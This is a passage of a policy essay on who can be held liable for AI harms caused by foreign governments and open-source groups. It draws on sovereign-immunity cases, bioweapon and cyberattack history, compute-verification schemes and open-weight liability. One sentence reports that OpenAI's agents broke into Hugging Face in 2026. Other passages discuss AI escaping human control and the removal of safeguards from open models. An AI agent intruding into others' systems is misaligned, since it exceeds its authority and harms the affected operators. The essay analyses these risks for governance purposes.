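The Ohio hospital would lose for the same reason. It suffered all its damage in Ohio, but the foreign laboratory trained the model abroad and let it escape there. Congress relaxed the rule in 2016 for physical harm from international terrorism, but the change does not cover mere negligence, so it would not help the hospital if the escape was an accident.

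British law also has an exception to state immunity for injuries in Britain. In 2022 England's High Court let Ghanem al-Masarir, a Saudi dissident living in London, sue Saudi Arabia under it for hacking his phones, because the judge did not think the whole wrong had to happen in Britain. The court awarded him about £3 million in January 2026.

### Missouri's judgment against China

Missouri sued China and eight other Chinese defendants, including the Communist Party and the Wuhan Institute of Virology, in April 2020. The Transnational Litigation Blog's *The $24 Billion Judgment Against China in Missouri’s COVID Suit* explains that the complaint made four claims. An appeals court ruled that immunity barred three of them, which alleged that the defendants had created a public nuisance, carried on an abnormally dangerous activity and let COVID spread. It allowed only the claim that the defendants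 had hoarded masks and other protective equipment. The court considered hoarding a commercial activity, for which states are not immune, because private traders can hoard goods too.

By analogy, an American victim could not sue a foreign government for letting a dangerous model escape, but might be able to sue if the government had sold access to the model in the United States and the sale caused the harm. A government with a secret military model would have no customers, so it would remain immune.

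Neither China nor any other defendant appeared in court in *Missouri v PRC* (2025), which was decided in March. The judge accepted an estimate that hoarding would cost Missouri $8.04 billion in tax revenue between 2020 and 2051, added $123 million for overpriced equipment, and tripled the total under antitrust law to $24.5 billion. The Transnational Litigation Blog calls these calculations fanciful because the judge did not consider how much of the loss had other causes, such as Missouri's own delay in telling people to stay at home.

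Mississippi won a similar judgment for more than $25 billion in November 2025. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog's *New Developments in U.S. Covid Litigation Against China* (2025), the judge imposed penalties of $1,000 for each of 20.8 million hoarded items ($20.8 billion) and $500 for each death. These figures would not help a government decide how much to spend on safety.

Missouri does not appear to have collected any money. A foreign state's property has a separate immunity from seizure, which is broader than the state's immunity from being sued. Missouri can seize Chinese government property only if the defendants used it for the commercial activity behind the claim, which was hoarding masks. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, it is hard to imagine what property that would be. Mississippi's lawyers pointed out that China owns $768.6 billion in US government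 bonds, but the bonds do not meet this test because China did not use them to hoard masks.

The Missouri Attorney General's Office nevertheless says it plans to seize land and financial assets. In November 2025, it asked the State Department to deliver the judgment to six of the nine defendants. Chimène Keitner, an international lawyer quoted by the Salina Post (2025), says the immunity protecting Chinese government property in America also protects American government property abroad. The United States would therefore put its own property abroad at risk if it let Missouri ignore that immunity.

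In August 2026 two of the defendants, the Hubei provincial government and the Chinese Academy of Sciences, hired an American law firm and asked the court to cancel the judgment, according to *湖北聘美律所挑战疫情赔偿判决 密苏里州回应* (2026) in The Epoch Times, a newspaper strongly opposed to the Chinese government. A court in Wuhan is also hearing a defamation case against Missouri. The Straits Times' *Chinese court hears COVID defamation case against US state of Missouri* (2026) puts the claim at 356 billion yuan, or about $53 billion, more than twice Missouri's award.

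### When is a developer part of the state?

American law distinguishes a state from its "agencies or instrumentalities," which include separate public bodies and companies in which the state owns most of the shares. Both have immunity from lawsuits, but judgments are easier to collect from an agency or instrumentality. If it does business in the United States and loses a case about commercial activity, victims can take any of its American property, even property it didn't use to cause the harm. According to the Transnational Litigation Blog, this made the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the Wuhan Institute of Virology the most exposed of Missouri's defendants. But Missouri had served both by email, which may not have been valid, and it left them out of its request to the State Department.

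Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, which trains the Falcon models, is a government research centre and would probably qualify for immunity in US courts. Humain, an AI company launched by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund in 2025, is harder to classify. The US Supreme Court held in *Dole Food v. Patrickson* (2003) that a company qualifies for immunity through state ownership only if the state directly owns a majority of its shares. If a court considered the fund separate from the Saudi state, Humain could not claim immunity on that basis, though it might argue that it performs a public function.

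The Transnational Litigation Blog's *U.S. Covid Lawsuits Against China* reports that a court in Florida let health workers sue PetroChina (America), part of a Chinese state-controlled oil group, because the immunity law did not cover the company.

Separate companies also protect the state's money. American courts generally refuse to make a government pay its company's debts, or to make one state company pay another's, for much the same reasons that they hesitate to make a private parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. A government could therefore put a hazardous project into a subsidiary with few assets, as a private group can. Even if the subsidiary had no immunity, victims could usually recover only what it owned.

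DeepSeek, the Chinese developer, is a private company whose founder made his money from a hedge fund. The Chinese government has considerable influence over such companies. Chinese law requires them to help with intelligence work, and state bodies have bought stakes of about 1% in parts of some technology companies, often with a board seat. But American courts look mainly at ownership and function, so this influence does not make a company immune from suit. If officials secretly told a private developer to release a dangerous model, victims could sue the developer but would struggle to sue the officials.

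The United States has a similar range of arrangements: laboratories run by federal employees, laboratories run by contractors, and private companies such as OpenAI that sell their models to the Pentagon. Only the government has sovereign immunity, so contractors and private companies have to rely on the contractor defence, an indemnity or a special law.

### The case against NSO Group

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells the spyware Pegasus to governments. In 2019 it used WhatsApp to target about 1,400 people's phones, and WhatsApp sued. NSO argued that it was immune because it had acted for foreign governments. A judge rejected the argument in 2020, an appeals court agreed in 2021, and the Supreme Court declined to intervene in 2023, according to heise's *US court bans NSO Group from installing spyware on WhatsApp*. The appeals court reasoned that Congress had decided which bodies share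 a state's immunity, and a private foreign company was not one of them.

WhatsApp won its case in late 2024, and in May 2025 a jury awarded it about $445,000 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages. That October, Judge Phyllis Hamilton cut the punitive damages to just over $4 million. According to SecurityWeek, this is nine times the compensation, in line with legal limits on such awards. The same limit would cut the punitive damages in Weil's drug-trial example from $20 million to $900,000 for each participant.

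The injunction worried NSO more than the damages did. Judge Hamilton permanently banned the company from targeting WhatsApp users, which NSO had said could "force NSO out of business," as SC Media's *Court cuts NSO Group’s damages to Meta by 97%* reports. NSO appealed the finding of liability, the damages and the injunction. Both sides were still submitting arguments in mid-2026, according to the Knight Institute's *WhatsApp v. NSO Group* (2026).

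Enforcing the injunction has been difficult. In June 2026, WhatsApp told the court that NSO was violating it, and described 23 new accounts that resembled NSO's earlier test accounts. WhatsApp would not fully explain how it had found them, because spyware companies could use the information to hide. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) reports Hamilton's October ruling that the evidence was not clear enough to hold NSO in contempt. Apple had dropped its own case against NSO in 2024 because it feared exposing security information.

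Individual victims have done worse against NSO than WhatsApp did. Journalists from El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO after Pegasus infected their phones. A court in California dismissed their case for a second time in September 2026, and they plan to appeal, according to the Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*.

WhatsApp's victory shows that private suppliers cannot rely on their customers' immunity. An AI company that built hacking agents for a foreign government could expect courts to treat it the same way. But the governments that used Pegasus paid WhatsApp nothing, and they can buy spyware from other suppliers.

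### Distillation and foreign private developers

Private foreign developers have no immunity, but American companies can still find it hard to sue them. A dispute over distillation, which means training a model on a rival's outputs, illustrates the difficulty. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude. OpenAI has made similar accusations against DeepSeek.

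Copyright is a weak basis for a claim because American law protects only works with a human author, so text that Claude wrote may have no copyright owner. A trade secret claim would also be hard to argue, because Claude's answers are available to any paying customer. Breach of contract is probably a better claim, because Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude's outputs to build competing models. But Anthropic would have to prove who was behind the accounts, and it might have to reveal how it detected them, something WhatsApp was reluctant to do.

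If Anthropic won, it could seize whatever the developer owned in the United States, which might be very little. For anything more, it would need a Chinese court to enforce the judgment. No treaty between the two countries requires this, but Chinese courts have enforced a few American money judgments anyway. A Wuhan court enforced one of the earliest in 2017, and the same court is now hearing the case against Missouri. A judge there might be less willing to help an American company collect from a leading Chinese AI developer.

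An injunction would not achieve much either once a developer had published its model's weights. A court could order the developer to take them down, but thousands of people might already have copies.

American courts have more leverage over foreign developers that want American customers. In September 2025 Disney, Universal and Warner Bros. Discovery sued MiniMax in California over a video generator that produced their characters. MiniMax sold the service to Americans, so a court could threaten its future sales. A developer that only publishes weights, or works only for its own government, has no American sales to lose.

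## What has restrained state programmes in biology and cyber, and would it work for AI?

Governments rarely have to fear damages because of sovereign immunity, but some have given up dangerous work anyway. In 1969 the United States stopped developing biological weapons. At about the same time, the Soviet Union decided to build a much larger programme in secret. Courts played no part in either decision, so they can't explain why the two countries chose differently.

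### A ban without inspectors

President Richard Nixon announced in November 1969 that the United States would destroy its biological weapons and limit its research to defence. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* describes the pressure he faced at home and abroad over the use of tear gas and Agent Orange in Vietnam. An accident in March 1968, when thousands of sheep died near an Army site in Utah after a nerve gas test, had also turned people against such weapons. Compensating the sheep's owner cost the Army very little, but the publicity led Congress to restrict open-air tests.

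Nixon's decision to give up germ weapons served American interests even if the Soviet Union did not do the same. His advisers thought the weapons slow and unpredictable, and the United States already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. Germ weapons are also cheap, so they would have helped poor countries more than rich ones.

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but it allows work for peaceful or protective purposes and has no inspectors. This gap is serious because a laboratory growing anthrax for a weapon looks much like one growing it for a vaccine. A state that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States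 rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and began a new biological weapons programme in the same year, according to *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016). The programme was meant to use genetic engineering to make germs deadlier than those found in nature. Soviet biologists helped bring it about because their field had fallen behind and a military programme could fund modern research.

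*Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities in the Soviet bioweapons programme and nearly 50 other institutes and plants, which worked under the cover of civilian ministries, the Academy of Sciences and Biopreparat, a supposedly commercial drug network. Biopreparat alone employed at least 30,000 people, yet foreign governments did not learn the programme's full size until senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992.

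### The anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk

In April 1979 people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city of 1.2 million, began to die of anthrax. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports that somebody at Compound 19, a military laboratory, had removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and not replaced it, and that the machines ran for several hours without it. Kanatjan Alibekov, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, gave PBS Frontline a similar account and said that hundreds of thousands might have died if the wind had blown towards the city that day.

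Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Police shot stray dogs, officials burned uninspected meat at checkpoints, and posters warned people about sick animals. Medical teams also handed out antibiotics and vaccinated tens of thousands of people, which made sense whatever the cause. Western newspapers reported the outbreak in early 1980, and American agencies said the germs had come from the laboratory.

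Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, spent years asking to investigate the outbreak in Sverdlovsk. In 1988 two Soviet doctors told an American audience that bad meat and sick animals had caused 96 cases and 64 deaths. Meselson and his colleagues found this plausible but wanted more evidence. They could not collect it in Sverdlovsk until June 1992, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

The KGB, the Soviet security service, had confiscated the hospital records, so Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues (1994) relied on other sources for *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. The new Russian government had listed 68 dead in order to compensate their families. The researchers visited relatives and survivors, read gravestones, and obtained local pathologists' notes on 42 autopsies. They identified 66 people who had died of anthrax. Other estimates range from 105 to 1,000, and the true number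 remains unknown.

The researchers then mapped where 66 of the patients, including some survivors, had probably been during the day in the first week of April. They placed 57 in a narrow strip running about 4 kilometres from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three more lived there. Farther south, sheep and cattle had died in six villages on the same line, up to 50 kilometres away.

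Five victims lived and worked outside the strip but had attended army reserve classes inside it that began on Monday 2 April. According to weather records from the city's airport, the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and did not do so again before the first people fell ill. The leak therefore almost certainly happened that Monday. Meselson and colleagues estimated that between a few milligrams and nearly a gram of spores escaped.

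This is very strong evidence, partly because the KGB could not confiscate the weather records or the gravestones. But it took 15 years to appear, and the researchers could get it only after a change of government. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet programme had broken the convention, but Zilinskas reports that senior officials under Vladimir Putin have gone back to calling it defensive.

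Nobody knows how often such accidents happen. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* describes Sverdlovsk as the only well-documented accident in a state weapons programme since the convention took effect, and states that there were almost certainly others.

### WannaCry and NotPetya

An accident with software is harder to keep inside one country. On 12 May 2017 a worm called WannaCry began encrypting files and demanding a ransom to unlock them. It reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and British hospitals cancelled an estimated 19,000 appointments. Estimates of the worldwide cost run from hundreds of millions of dollars to $4 billion. Marcus Hutchins, a British researcher, stopped it by registering a web address that the worm checked before spreading.

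The US National Security Agency had discovered the Windows flaw that WannaCry used and kept it secret in order to exploit it. Hackers obtained the agency's tool and published it in April 2017, and North Korea then built WannaCry around that tool. The agency had let a hazardous product escape, much as Compound 19 had, but British hospitals had no realistic way to make it pay for the damage.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. Russian military intelligence hid it in an update to accounting software that many Ukrainian firms used. It looked like ransomware, but victims could not recover their files even if they paid. It spread through company networks to the shipping line Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others outside Ukraine. The White House put the total damage at $10 billion.

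Investigators identified the culprits behind WannaCry and NotPetya much faster than they had at Sverdlovsk. WannaCry shared code with earlier North Korean malware, and the FBI found that the hackers had reused email accounts and internet addresses from other attacks. NotPetya resembled tools from earlier attacks on Ukraine's power grid. The United States and Britain had publicly blamed North Korea for WannaCry by December 2017 and Russia for NotPetya by February 2018.

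The United States charged three North Koreans over a series of attacks that included WannaCry, and six Russian officers over NotPetya and other operations. It also imposed sanctions, and the European Union did the same in 2020. None of the nine is known to have appeared in an American court. They can no longer travel safely to many countries, but their governments do not intend to hand them over.

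These measures did not stop either country's cyberattacks. The Russian unit behind NotPetya tried again to cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2022, and the FBI blamed North Korea for stealing about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. As of 2025, neither government was known to have released another worm as costly as NotPetya. They may have decided that such worms were too hard to control, since NotPetya also damaged Russian companies.

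China provides the best evidence that exposure can restrain state hacking. The United States charged five Chinese officers with commercial spying in 2014 and prepared sanctions the next year. President Xi Jinping then promised that China would not steal trade secrets for its companies. The security firm FireEye found in 2016 that break-ins by groups it believed to be Chinese had fallen by about 90% in two years. But the fall began before Xi's promise, when he was also reorganising the army, and some hackers may have become harder to detect. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

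If the threat did influence China, trade is a likely reason, because China sold far more to the United States than Russia or North Korea did. A government building frontier AI might also care about its trade, but the threat would work only if other countries knew what it had done. Investigators often identify hackers by the code they reuse, and AI agents can write new code for each attack, so finding the culprit could become harder. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, and the public learned who was responsible only because OpenAI admitted it, which a secret state programme probably would not do.

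### Merck's insurance claim

NotPetya infected about 40,000 of Merck's computers and cost the company some $1.4 billion. Merck's property insurance covered damage to data and software, but its insurers refused to pay. They argued that Russia had carried out the attack and that the policy excluded "hostile or warlike action" by a government.

A New Jersey judge ruled for Merck in December 2021, and an appeals court agreed in May 2023. The appeals court read the exclusion as covering military action, not a cyberattack on a company that had nothing to do with the fighting. Insurers had been using similar language for decades and could have rewritten it to exclude cyberattacks. The remaining insurers settled in January 2024, before the state's highest court heard the case.

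Insurers had already begun to rewrite their policies. Lloyd's of London told its insurers that from March 2023 their standalone cyber policies had to exclude losses from war and from state-backed attacks that seriously damage a country's ability to function. The policies also had to explain how the insurer would decide whether a state was responsible. This could leave a victim arguing with its insurer over evidence that only intelligence agencies have.

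A company harmed by a state's AI might therefore have no insurance cover for the damage if the state had used the AI in an attack. It is less clear whether insurance would cover an accidental escape, because the usual exclusions concern operations that a state carries out against somebody else's computers. Either way, the dispute is over whether the victim or its insurer bears the loss. Russia paid no premium for Merck's insurance, and the outcome of Merck's case did not change what Russia paid.

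### Do governments want limits on AI?

Nixon gave up biological weapons that his advisers thought were nearly useless. Most leaders, by contrast, expect AI to strengthen both their armies and their economies. But they have another selfish reason for caution, because a system that escapes its government's control could hurt that government first.

Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the dangers that researchers at Anthropic describe, as The Straits Times (2026) reports in *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that an official Chinese safety framework warns that AI may start to speed up its own development. Thorbecke wants the United States and China to slow down and to let their companies and researchers share safety information directly.

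In November 2026, an essay in *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that conflict with what people want and threaten human survival. In *Trump on superintelligence*, the blogger jacquesthibs (2026) cites the China specialist Matt Sheehan, who considers this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative outlet. But the essay did not call for slowing down, and some readers think it expressed only the journal's view.

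Four days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, President Donald Trump said the two had agreed to "do some joint guardrails" for AI. His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they also agreed that humans should stay involved in military decisions. China's account of the meeting was short and added little.

Britain has a more detailed plan, a "Manchester Compact" that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants the G20 countries to agree while Britain holds the group's presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four aims. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should disclose risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of "bad actors".

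An independent check can find that a developer ignored the best available safety methods, but it cannot yet establish that a very capable model is safe. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models, said that current ways of making AI safe have "significant limitations" and may not work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

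Britain will also have to deal with American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a very tight timetable, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of reporting by Politico. Burnham is putting the international agreement ahead of a British AI law (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, 2026), so Britain could end up with neither if the talks stall.

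The four aims do not mention military or intelligence programmes. A government could require its companies to report incidents while keeping its own project secret. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention while it was expanding its biological weapons programme, so a signature on the Compact would not be much evidence of restraint without some way to verify compliance.

### Checking an agreement through chips and data centres

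Inspection has worked better against chemical weapons, which have their own treaty and a permanent body of inspectors. The inspectors confirmed in 2023 that member states had destroyed every stockpile they had declared, but could not guarantee that states had declared everything. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, handed over its declared stocks, and used nerve gas again in 2017.

An AI agreement could begin by counting chips. Suppose two countries agree that neither will use more than 10²⁷ operations (FLOP) to train a model without telling the other. If a chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, 100,000 chips would reach the limit in about 290 days. A government that hid 10,000 chips from inspectors would need nearly eight years to reach it with those chips. The inspectors could therefore overlook a few thousand chips and still catch a forbidden training run, if they visited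 the large sites often enough.

The example assumes that a dangerous model still needs 10²⁷ operations. Better methods reduce that number every year, so the two countries would have to keep lowering the limit.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI hardware and rates how close each is to working. These are the ones that matter most for a treaty.

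| Method | How it works | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Inspectors visit data centres and chip factories | Usable now |
| Power monitoring | Electricity use and heat reveal large computing sites | Usable now, but only for rough detection |
| Chip registry | Officials record each advanced chip from factory to disposal | Near-term |
| Location checks | Trusted servers measure how quickly a chip answers a coded message | Near-term, using software |
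| Counters on chips | The chip keeps a secure record of how many operations it performs | Needs research |
| Proof of training | The developer saves copies of the model during training, and inspectors repeat parts of the work | Needs research |
| Off-switches | The chip stops unless somebody renews its licence | Needs research |
| Joint approval | A large training run starts only after several governments sign a digital permit | Speculative |

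Location checks are possible because no signal travels faster than light. If a chip answers a server within a thousandth of a second, it cannot be on another continent. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years, so governments could afford to start before they have agreed on anything else.

The methods that work now mostly reveal where the computers are, and reveal much less about what they are doing. Power monitoring, for example, cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Software can recognise AI training from a computer's activity with 95% accuracy, but researchers measured that when nobody was trying to fool the software, as a state programme would.

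Inspectors could learn more from proof of training. During training, the developer would regularly save the model's weights and record which data it used next. Inspectors could pick a few of the intervals between saves, repeat the calculations and check that they got the same result. A developer that had secretly trained on other data, or for longer than it admitted, would have to forge a consistent record. The inspectors would need a computer that both sides trusted, and nobody has yet shown that the method is secure at the scale of a frontier model.

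Counters on chips have a similar problem. Nvidia's H100 chip already counts its operations, but its designers built the counters to find faults, and Ansari thinks a determined owner could tamper with them. A government could also take a chip apart in a laboratory. Ansari argues that this would be too slow to repeat on thousands of chips, and that for a treaty, it matters more that chips show signs of tampering than that nobody can break them. The larger danger is that a government secretly alters the design before the factory makes the chips.

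Time may be the biggest obstacle. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters and similar features would take 18 months to four years to develop, and four more years to become widespread. If chipmakers had started in April 2026, when the paper appeared, the new chips would be common between late 2031 and early 2034. Governments can insist on such features only while a few companies make nearly all advanced chips. Ansari thinks this leverage could fade by about 2032 or last until about 2036. If it fades by about 2032, most of the projected dates for the new chips would be too late.

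Developers may also learn to spread training over many small sites, which would make a large project harder to find. Most of these methods concern training, but a government that already had a dangerous model could copy it to an ordinary data centre and use it there. Ansari found no complete plan for monitoring such use.

The ratings are one researcher's reading of published work, and companies or intelligence agencies may have made more progress in secret. The ratings still support starting with a modest agreement. The United States and China could exchange lists of large data centres, check the locations of chips and let inspectors visit, using methods that exist or nearly exist. Ansari also recommends building up in stages, and notes that nuclear controls began with agreements between two countries.

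### Threatening to sabotage a rival

Inspectors can report a violation but cannot stop it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes a way to stop it. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. They argue that no major power would let a rival build AI far more capable than humans, because the rival might use it to dominate everybody else or might lose control of it. Other states would therefore sabotage the project, covertly at first and, as a last resort, by attacking its data centres.

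The three call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat already exists and that governments should make it more stable. States would tell one another what would provoke sabotage, build data centres away from cities, and allow enough inspection to prevent attacks by mistake.

This threat targets the project itself, which is what a government racing for AI cares about most. Unlike a lawsuit, it does not depend on courts, money or consent. It could also make governments more willing to accept inspections, which they could use to show that they had not crossed the line.

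Critics doubt that governments could tell when to act. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold calls this an observability problem. A state will act too late if it underestimates its rival, and may attack a harmless project if it overestimates it. Nuclear deterrence is easier in this respect because a missile launch is hard to miss, whereas progress in AI can come from a better training method that leaves no trace outside the lab.

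Analysts at RAND, an American research institute, also questioned whether sabotage would work reliably and warned that it could lead to war. Around 2010, the Stuxnet worm, which most experts believe the United States and Israel created, wrecked roughly 1,000 of the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and later installed many more. The worm also spread to computers far outside Iran. An AI project could recover even faster than Iran did if it kept copies of its model elsewhere.

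Deterrence also requires a state to reveal some of what it can do, which is awkward when the weapon depends on secrecy. In 1938 a Soviet marshal, Kliment Voroshilov, publicly warned that his country was "fully prepared" to answer a gas or germ attack in kind. Zilinskas says civilian leaders considered this a serious blunder, because the Soviet Union had been pretending not to have such weapons. A government that described how it could disable a rival's data centre would be telling the rival what to repair, but if it kept the method secret, the rival might not believe the threat.

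Hendrycks and his co-authors are probably right that governments will consider sabotage if they become frightened enough, but it is much less certain that this fear would make anyone careful. A government that expected an attack might hide its project, spread it over more sites or hurry to finish first, any of which would make an accident more likely or harder to detect.

### Inspectors, legislators and whistleblowers at home

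People inside a programme usually know about its dangers before foreign governments do. The Soviet scientists who exposed Biopreparat had no safe way to object at home and had to leave the country. By then the programme had been running for about 17 years. A secret AI project might employ far fewer people who could defect, especially if AI did much of the research.

Democracies have some official ways to find out what secret programmes are doing. In 1970 Nixon extended his ban to toxins, but a CIA scientist kept about 11 grams of shellfish poison, enough to kill thousands of people. The agency discovered it during an internal search in 1975, and a Senate committee held public hearings. Even though the country had renounced the weapons voluntarily, someone still had to check that officials had obeyed the president's order.

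American departments have inspectors general, who can read internal records, question staff and report to Congress. An inspector general could check whether a government laboratory had tested a model before connecting it to a network, and could see secrets that a court might never see. But inspectors general cannot order a project to stop, and the defence secretary can block some investigations on national security grounds. They also risk dismissal by the president. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

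Congress has more power, because it can refuse to pay for a programme, but it first has to know that the programme exists and understand what it does. The Pentagon describes its most secret projects to only a handful of senior members, who cannot discuss them with outside experts. Few of these members could judge whether a laboratory had tested a model properly. Congress could require the laboratory to report every escape or serious test failure within a few days, and give the inspector general technical staff who can examine the computer logs.

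Employees of American intelligence agencies can take an urgent concern to an inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency should send it to Congress within seven more days. In 2019 the acting director of national intelligence held back a credible complaint about Trump's dealings with Ukraine. It reached Congress several weeks late, after the inspector general had told lawmakers that it existed. If an employee tried to stop a test of a dangerous AI system this way, a similar delay could last until after the test was over.

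## Who answers for a model made by a dispersed open-source group?

Unlike secret state programmes, open-source groups mostly work in public and let anyone read their code. This makes their models easy to inspect, but someone harmed by one may still not know whom to sue, and may find that nobody in the group could pay.

### Companies, charities and crowds

In July 2020 a few volunteers on a chat server called EleutherAI set out to copy OpenAI's GPT-3. They borrowed computing power from companies, trained several smaller models and gave the weights away. EleutherAI was neither a company nor a charity until early 2023, when they set up a non-profit institute.

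LAION, which compiled image data used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, is a registered non-profit association in Germany. It has little money, but a photographer was able to sue it in Hamburg for copying one of his pictures. He lost the case in 2024.

More than 1,000 researchers helped build BLOOM, a language model released in 2022. Hugging Face coordinated the work, and the model was trained on a French public supercomputer. Someone harmed by the model could at least try to sue Hugging Face, although it did not make all the decisions.

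Some start-ups train models on other people's computers. In 2024 Prime Intellect trained its INTELLECT-1 model on machines that several owners had contributed from different continents. Bittensor, a blockchain network, pays participants in its own cryptocurrency for computing power and trained models. Participants may know one another only by their digital wallet addresses. Such groups already train and publish models, though they may not be able to reach the frontier.

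Rich companies publish weights too. Meta released Llama, and a court can easily find Meta. But open release can weaken deterrence even for a rich company, because it makes it harder for victims to prove which model hurt them. In the earlier example, a company that could pay in full took a $1 billion precaution because it saved $4 billion in expected damages. If open release cut the victims' chance of winning to one in five, the precaution would save only $800 million, which is less than it cost, and the company would not take it.

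### What a victim would have to prove

Suppose a criminal downloads a volunteer group's model and uses it to shut down an Ohio hospital's computers. The hospital first has to work out which model the criminal used. A company that runs a model on its own servers can log what customers do with it, but a model on the criminal's machine can run without leaving any record with its developer.

Ramakrishnan thinks this gives developers a perverse reason to publish weights. Suppose open release raises the chance of a disaster from 1% to 1.5%, but lowers the chance of tracing the model from 80% to 40%. Under strict liability, the chance that the developer has to pay falls from 0.8% to 0.6%, even though a disaster has become more likely. Under negligence, a court may decide that the release itself was careless, which gives the developer a reason to keep the weights private.

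American courts have sometimes helped victims who could not identify the maker of a product. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), women had fallen ill because their mothers took the drug DES during pregnancy. The women could not tell which company had made the pills, so California's highest court let them claim from the manufacturers in proportion to each company's market share. A court would struggle to do this for open models, because nobody knows how many copies are in use or what people do with them.

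*Untangling AI Openness* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2026) observes that open-source licences almost universally offer software "as is" and deny liability for any damage. These terms may protect the group from a business that downloaded the model and agreed to them, but they should not protect it from the hospital, which never did. The hospital may have more trouble with the rule that generally prevents negligence claims for purely financial losses. A patient injured by the shutdown would not face that problem.

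American product liability lets the victim of a defective product sue without showing who was careless, but it covers only goods that somebody sells or distributes commercially. It almost certainly does not reach a group that has no commercial motive for releasing a model. A federal court in Florida accepted in 2025 that a company's chatbot was a product, and Ramakrishnan thinks product liability could arguably reach a company that publishes weights to promote its other business.

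Negligence law still applies to a dispersed open-source group. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a developer publishes a model without properly testing whether it encourages self-harm, and a teenager who downloads it comes to harm. The developer could be liable for poor testing even though it sold nothing. Courts could also extend product liability to free releases, but that rule covers everyone in the chain of distribution, so a hobbyist who had merely built the model into an app might be liable too.

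The group can also blame whoever changed the model. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about AI, further trained EleutherAI's GPT-J on more than three years of posts from a notoriously offensive message board. EleutherAI had no part in this. Nobel and colleagues explain that developers can argue that they lost control of the model on release, and that users can remove any safeguards built into an open model.

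That last argument has become weaker. In 2025, researchers from EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed texts about dangerous biology from a small model's training data. The model remained poor at the subject even after they trained it on about 300 million tokens (word fragments) of such material. The method is not a complete safeguard, because the model could still use dangerous information that a user supplied, but a court could now ask why a developer had not tried it.

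Nobody can recall published weights, whereas a company that runs its own chatbot can correct it or switch it off. Hugging Face blocked downloads of Kilcher's model within days, but by then people had downloaded it more than 1,000 times. Nobel and colleagues add that developers have no practical way even to warn all the honest users of a fault. A developer of open weights therefore has to take precautions before release, when it knows least about how people will use the model.

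A group that publishes only its weights gives plaintiffs less evidence than one that also publishes its safety tests. Nobel and colleagues conclude that the most irreversible form of release may carry the least legal risk.

### What the public gains from open models

Outsiders can check an open model far more thoroughly than a closed one. Nobel and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that hits a Black woman in a wheelchair at night. With access to the whole system, investigators could find out whether the training data included enough people like her, whether the car mistook her for a shadow, and whether somebody had tampered with it. Open data also lets outsiders find serious faults. In 2023, a Stanford researcher discovered images of child abuse through LAION's public dataset. LAION withdrew the dataset and later released a cleaned version.

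Open models are also cheap to use. A hospital or university can run one on its own computers without paying per question, and can adapt it to a specialised task. Nobel and colleagues list uses in medicine, weather forecasting and materials science. *Governing Open Foundation Models* (2023), from Stanford University, argues that such models promote competition, speed up innovation and spread power more widely.

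Ramaswamy and Perault (2026), in *Asserting American Leadership in Open Source AI*, expect start-ups and researchers around the world to build mostly on open tools because these are cheap and easy to modify. Ramaswamy and Perault work for Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm with a financial interest in the matter, but their point about cost is sound. Nobel and colleagues are more cautious about competition, because a start-up with free model weights may still have to rent computers from the companies it hopes to challenge.

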